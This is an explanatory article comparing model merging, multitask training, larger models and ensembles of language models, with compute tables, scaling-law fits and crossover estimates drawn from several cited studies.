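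A better base model may also help by making the weight changes from fine-tuning smaller. A model that already does a task fairly well has less to learn, so its experts may stay closer to the base and to each other. Yadav does not report how much the experts' weights changed, so we can't tell from the results how much of the benefit of instruction tuning comes from smaller changes.

Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence that large weight changes cause harm, because they varied the size of the changes while keeping the base model, and therefore its size, fixed. The results of Hitit and colleagues also suggest that large changes cause harm. TSV-Merge and Iso-C, the rules that reduced accuracy most, generally moved the weights by a distance of 100 to more than 300, while the other rules mostly stayed below 50. They also moved the 8-billion-parameter models further than the smaller ones,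 and TSV-Merge reduced the larger model's accuracy more in both families. Part of the extra distance is expected, since a model with more weights moves further even if each weight changes by the same amount.

The main evidence that size has a separate effect is the improvement that remained under task arithmetic in Kozodoi's models and the smaller decline with eight experts in Yadav's plain 64-billion-parameter model. In both cases, the larger model also differed in the quality of its base, and possibly in how much its experts' weights had changed. None of these experiments held both constant while comparing sizes. Larger models often merge better on tasks, but a better base and smaller weight changes could explain most of the advantage.

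## When does combining models beat training a larger one?

A developer with spare compute can train a larger model, merge more experts, fine-tune one model on every domain, or train several models and average their predictions. These options require different amounts of compute to train and to run. In the table, the model has N parameters and is pretrained on D tokens, and each of the k domains has n tokens of fine-tuning data.

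| Option | Training compute | Parameters that run for each token |
|---|---|---|
| One model k times as large, same text | 6kND | kN |
| Ensemble of k separately pretrained models | 6kND | kN |
| k merged experts | 6ND + 6kNn | N |
| Multitask training | 6ND + 6kNn | N |

An ensemble therefore takes about as much compute as a single model with the same total number of parameters. Merging takes about as much as multitask training, apart from the averaging. If the base model is public, 6ND drops out of the last two rows, so both take much less compute than pretraining any model.

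### A larger base or more experts?

According to the merging law that Wang and colleagues fitted for biology, the better choice depends on the size of the base model. The table compares the change in loss, in nats per token, from moving to the next larger Qwen2.5 base model with the change from merging nine experts instead of using one.

| Change of base, in parameters | Saved by the larger base | Saved by nine experts instead of one |
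|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 billion | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 to 3 billion | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 3 to 7 billion | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 7 to 14 billion | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 14 to 32 billion | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 32 to 72 billion | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The loss floor falls more slowly as the base model grows, while the merging tail for biology hardly changes. For biology, doubling the base therefore reduces loss more than merging nine experts when the base has fewer than about a billion parameters, and less when it is larger. The same calculation puts the crossover at about 0.4 billion parameters for algebra and 2 billion for code. Above the crossover, merging's advantage soon becomes large. According to the biology fit, reducing the loss of a 32-billion-parameter base by another 0.14 nats through size alone would take well over a trillion parameters, though this estimate extrapolates far beyond the data.

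With DARE, eight merged experts with 32 billion parameters each had nearly the same measured loss, averaged over all nine domains, as a single expert with 72 billion (0.463 and 0.464). The merged model is less than half the size, so it needs much less compute to run. Using both larger experts and merging reduced the loss further, to 0.425 for eight merged experts with 72 billion parameters each.

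But this comparison ignores the compute needed to train the experts. Fine-tuning nine experts takes about as much compute as fine-tuning one expert nine times as large, if each trains on the same number of tokens. For biology, the larger expert has the lower loss if the smaller base model has fewer than about 12 billion parameters, and merging the nine experts gives the lower loss above that size. The larger expert would also take nine times as much compute to run, which favours merging for a heavily used model even below 12 billion parameters.

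These figures also overstate the benefit of merging, because the scaling law's single expert is picked at random, whereas a developer who needs only biology would train just the biology expert. The comparison is fairer for a developer who needs one model for all nine domains, but the main alternative to merging is then multitask training.

### Merging or multitask training?

Averaging weights takes little compute. Wang and colleagues merged nine experts at each of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The seven merges took 1.1 to 1.4 GPU-hours in total, depending on the merging rule. Plain averaging took 48 seconds for the smallest model and 38 minutes for the largest.

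By a rough estimate, training the experts took about a thousand times as much compute as merging them. The nine domains had about 236,000 training problems, and each expert trained on its share twice. If the average problem and solution have 5,000 tokens and a GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, training on all the problems at all seven sizes would take about 1,300 GPU-hours. Both assumptions could easily be off by a factor of two.

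The estimate for a multitask model also applies to the nine experts, because both train on the same problems. Merging therefore reduces compute by a factor of a thousand only if the experts already exist. If a developer has to train them first, the two methods use almost the same amount of compute.

Wang and colleagues conclude that merging "approaches" multitask training in quality, but they compare the two on a normalised scale, which does not show the difference in nats. With Yadav's instruction-tuned models, multitask training did better at every size on the tasks the experts were trained on, and merging did better on new tasks only at the largest size.

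Multitask training is usually the better choice if all the data is in one place and nobody has trained the experts yet. Merging makes more sense when the experts are public, or when their owners can share weights but not data. Merging also makes later changes easier. To add a tenth domain, a developer trains one expert and repeats a merge that takes minutes, whereas a multitask model may need retraining on all ten domains to avoid forgetting the first nine.

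### How much of the loss an ensemble removes

An ensemble is an alternative to a larger model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mostly use geometric pooling, which averages the members' log-probabilities and rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and one model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives both 0.5. The pooled probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. If the first token comes next, the members' average loss is 0.40 and the ensemble's is 0.29. If the second comes next, the losses are 1.50 and 1.39. The ensemble's loss is 0.11 lower in both cases, and this difference is the spread.

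The spread therefore depends only on how much the members disagree, and it divides their reducible loss into two parts:

average member loss − E = spread + (ensemble loss − E)

The last term contains the errors that the members share. Adding members recovers more of the spread, but with diminishing returns. An ensemble of S similar models recovers about 1 − 1/S of what an unlimited number would, so two models recover about half and three recover about two thirds.

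The researchers measured the spread in 72 groups of public models and in 35 settings with their own small byte-level models. In each family, the spread fell with model size approximately as

spread = c/N^γ

with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20. The shared errors fell faster. The table gives their fits for web pages from August 2026, with the share of reducible loss that an unlimited ensemble of trillion-parameter models would remove. The ranges in brackets come from the uncertainty in the loss floor, E.

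| Family | Exponent for spread | Exponent for shared errors | Share removed at a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.20 | 0.29 | 19% (12–23%) |
| DataDecide, C4 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 17% (10–20%) |
| DataDecide, Dolma | 0.15 | 0.26 | 19% (11–23%) |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 pairs | 0.12 | 0.28 | 33% (17–42%) |
| Delphi | 0.20 | 0.33 | 20% (11–25%) |
| Byte-level models | 0.08 | 0.17 | 13% (10–14%) |

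As models grow, averaging lowers the loss by fewer nats but removes a larger share of the remaining reducible loss. Even so, no ensemble in these families would remove most of the reducible loss at a trillion parameters. The Qwen figure is higher partly because its pairs combine models from two generations with different training data and methods, so their predictions differ more than those of two runs of the same recipe would.

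Whether the share grows with model size depends on the loss floor, E. If E were zero, the trend would reverse in all four groups of public models. In the fits that test this, the trend reverses at floors of 0.14 to 0.20 nats per byte, well below the estimated range of 0.26 to 0.33, so it is fairly safe if that range is roughly right. The researchers also checked the trend without estimating E, by treating a stronger model's predictions as the true probabilities. The share again rose overall with size in all five families they tested, though its level depended on which stronger model they chose.

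One likely reason for the slow decline is that disagreement becomes concentrated on difficult tokens. When the researchers grouped tokens by how uncertain a fixed model was about them, the spread fell more slowly for the harder groups. Beyond 25 bytes per parameter, more training data made little difference to the spread.

### The size at which an ensemble overtakes a larger model

An ensemble of S models beats one larger model if the spread exceeds the amount by which the larger model improves on an average member. Suppose that the larger model has SN parameters and trains on the same D tokens as each member. By the Chinchilla law, the data term is the same for both, so the larger model improves on a member by

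A/N^α − A/(SN)^α = A(1 − S^−α)/N^α

The ensemble improves on the same member by (1 − 1/S)c/N^γ. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives the crossover:

N* = [A(1 − S^−α) / (c(1 − 1/S))]^(1/(α − γ))

If α is larger than γ, the benefit of a larger model shrinks faster than the benefit of averaging, and the ensemble is better when its members have more than N* parameters. If the exponents were equal, the same option would be better at every size.

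For example, take α = 0.3 and γ = 0.15, and suppose that at a billion parameters the size term is 0.30 nats and the full spread is 0.06. Doubling a billion-parameter model would then save 0.056 nats, while averaging two such models would save 0.030. The ratio is 1.88, and raising it to the power 1/(α − γ) = 1/0.15 puts the crossover at 67 billion parameters per member. If γ were 0.20, the crossover would be at about 540 billion. Because α − γ is small, modest errors in either exponent move the crossover by a large factor.

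Training the larger model on the same number of tokens may understate the benefit of the extra compute, because a developer could use some of it to train on more text. If α equals the data exponent, the best use of S times the compute is a model with √S times the parameters, trained on √S times the text. Both terms of the loss then shrink, and A(1 − S^−α) in the formula becomes 2A(1 − S^(−α/2)). In the example, this raises the crossover from 67 to 93 billion. The larger model also takes less compute to run than an ensemble of two, because it has 1.4N parameters instead of 2N.

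Ravanbakhsh and colleagues calculated the size at which a combined pair of models would overtake a single model in two public model families. With the training data fixed, this crossover for Pythia is between 2.9 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member. With the total training compute fixed, it is between 20 billion and 750 billion parameters per member for DataDecide models trained on C4. Three models would overtake a pair only at much larger sizes, at least 1.3 trillion parameters per member for DataDecide. These ranges include only the uncertainty in the loss floor, so the full ranges are wider.

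### What the measured ensembles did

Most of the ensembles in the study still had a higher loss than a single model with the same budget. The table shows this for the byte-level models, which all trained on the same 8.5 billion bytes. The losses are in nats per byte, and those in the last column are interpolated from the losses of the single models.

| Parameters per model | One model | Pair | One model twice the size |
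|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 million | 0.942 | 0.923 | 0.894 |
| 21 million | 0.859 | 0.844 | 0.822 |
| 51 million | 0.813 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

The pair's disadvantage falls from about 0.03 to just under 0.015 over this range. This is the trend the theory predicts, but it doesn't show that the curves eventually cross.

One pair of DataDecide models, with 371 million parameters each, beat a model with 759 million parameters trained on the same 29.5 billion tokens. The pair's loss was 0.559 nats per byte, and the larger model's was 0.565. But a model with 598 million parameters, trained on more text with almost the same compute as the pair, tied with it. These models were also at different points in their learning-rate schedules, which may explain part of the pair's win.

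Ensembles did better on specialised text, including chess games, musical notation, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs. The models' predictions differed more on such text, by up to several times as much as on web pages, and many ensembles beat a single model with the same budget. Developers who expect unfamiliar inputs therefore have more reason to consider an ensemble than the web-page results suggest.

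These comparisons use members of similar quality. The spread measures the ensemble's improvement over its average member, so if one member is much better than the others, the ensemble can beat the average and still do worse than that member.

### Why shared training helps merging but hurts ensembles

An ensemble would be cheaper if its members shared the first part of their training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this by copying partly trained byte-level models. The original and the copy then trained on the same remaining text in different orders. Compared with two independent runs, the share of the spread lost was about

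0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

where b/T is the fraction of training that the two models share. For a pair, sharing a fraction of the run saves half that fraction of the total compute.

| Training shared | Compute saved for a pair | Spread lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 31% |
| 50% | 25% | 63% |
| 90% | 45% | 82% |

Sharing even a small part of the run therefore removes much of the spread. The law predicts that models sharing all their training lose 86% of the spread, but such models are identical and lose all of it, so the law can't hold up to full sharing. It is also based on models with at most 170 million parameters and a single shared run at each size. The largest model lost less of the spread than the smaller ones. When models shared 62.5% of their training, the loss was 75% at 2.7 million parameters and 62% at 170 million. If this trend continues, branching late might remove less of the spread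 for large models.

Fine-tuning with LoRA from a shared model reduced the spread further, to between a quarter and a half of that for pairs that branched at the same point and updated all their weights. The optimiser settings also differed, so the small number of trainable weights may not be the only cause.

Training the models to disagree didn't help much either. In another experiment, rewarding a late branch for differing from the original made the spread 2.3 to 2.7 times as large, but it also raised the members' average loss, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the benefit.

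Weight averaging, by contrast, works best for models that have stayed close together. In Frankle's experiments, copies of the image network ResNet-50 had to share about 20% of their training before their weights could be averaged with little loss. By the late-branching law, sharing that much training would reduce an ensemble's spread by about 42%. The law comes from language models, so applying it to an image network only illustrates the conflict.

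Merging and ensembling are closely related for models whose weights are close together. If the scores that a network gives to each token change linearly between two sets of weights, averaging the weights also averages the scores. The merged model then makes the same predictions as geometric pooling, but only one model has to run. However, models close enough for this to work tend to have little disagreement to average out. Independently pretrained models disagree much more, but their weights can't usually be averaged, so every model in the ensemble has to run.

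### When text is scarce

The case for ensembles is much stronger when a developer has plenty of compute but little text. Kim and colleagues studied this in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, using only 200 million tokens. They prevented the overfitting that made larger models worse by using up to about 30 times the usual weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, and by tuning the learning rate and number of passes for each size. The loss then fell steadily with size:

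L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions. Even an infinitely large model would therefore reach only 3.43 nats per token on this amount of text.

An ensemble of 300-million-parameter models did better. Its loss approached 3.34 as members were added and fell below 3.43 with only three. The formula gives 3.60 for one such model and 3.51 for a model with 600 million parameters. If the gap to 3.34 shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of members, as it roughly did, two members would reach about 3.47. Two small models would therefore beat one model of twice the size, and they are thousands of times smaller than the crossover sizes predicted for Pythia.

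This fits the crossover condition. Extra parameters help less when there is too little text to learn from, so a larger model has less of an advantage over each of the combined models, while averaging still removes the errors that differ between runs. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that a single training run tends to learn only some of the useful patterns in the data, and that different runs learn different ones.

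The best settings for an ensemble also differ from those for a single model. Training each member for more passes and with less weight decay made the individual models worse but lowered the limit for the ensemble's loss from 3.34 to 3.27. Averaging the members' outputs removes some of the damage from overfitting, so members can fit their training text more closely than a single model should.

Combining more models and making each one larger gave the lowest loss limit. Kim and colleagues estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. This figure compares two extrapolated limits, so it is less certain than the measured losses. The limit of 3.43 is extrapolated from only four model sizes, though it changed by at most 0.02 when they repeated the runs with different random seeds. They expect a similar advantage with more text, but that is also an extrapolation.

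In a more practical test, an existing model was trained further on mathematical text. An ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens did better than a single model trained in the standard way on all 73 billion.

Distillation, which here means training a single model to imitate an ensemble, can reduce the compute needed to run the result. The researchers distilled an ensemble of eight into one 300-million-parameter model. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model of that size, took an eighth of the compute to run, and had a loss below 3.43. The developer still has to train all eight members and then the imitator, so distillation suits a model that will be used heavily.

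The crossover formula isn't reliable for repeated text, because it simply adds a size term and a data term. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that additive laws fit experiments with repeated text substantially worse than a law in which size and data interact. To get more from limited text, they also tested adding a second training objective, predicting the next token with some of the input hidden at random. They estimate that this helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. That is far less than the 5.17 times estimated for the best ensembles, but it needs only one model and no extra compute to run it.
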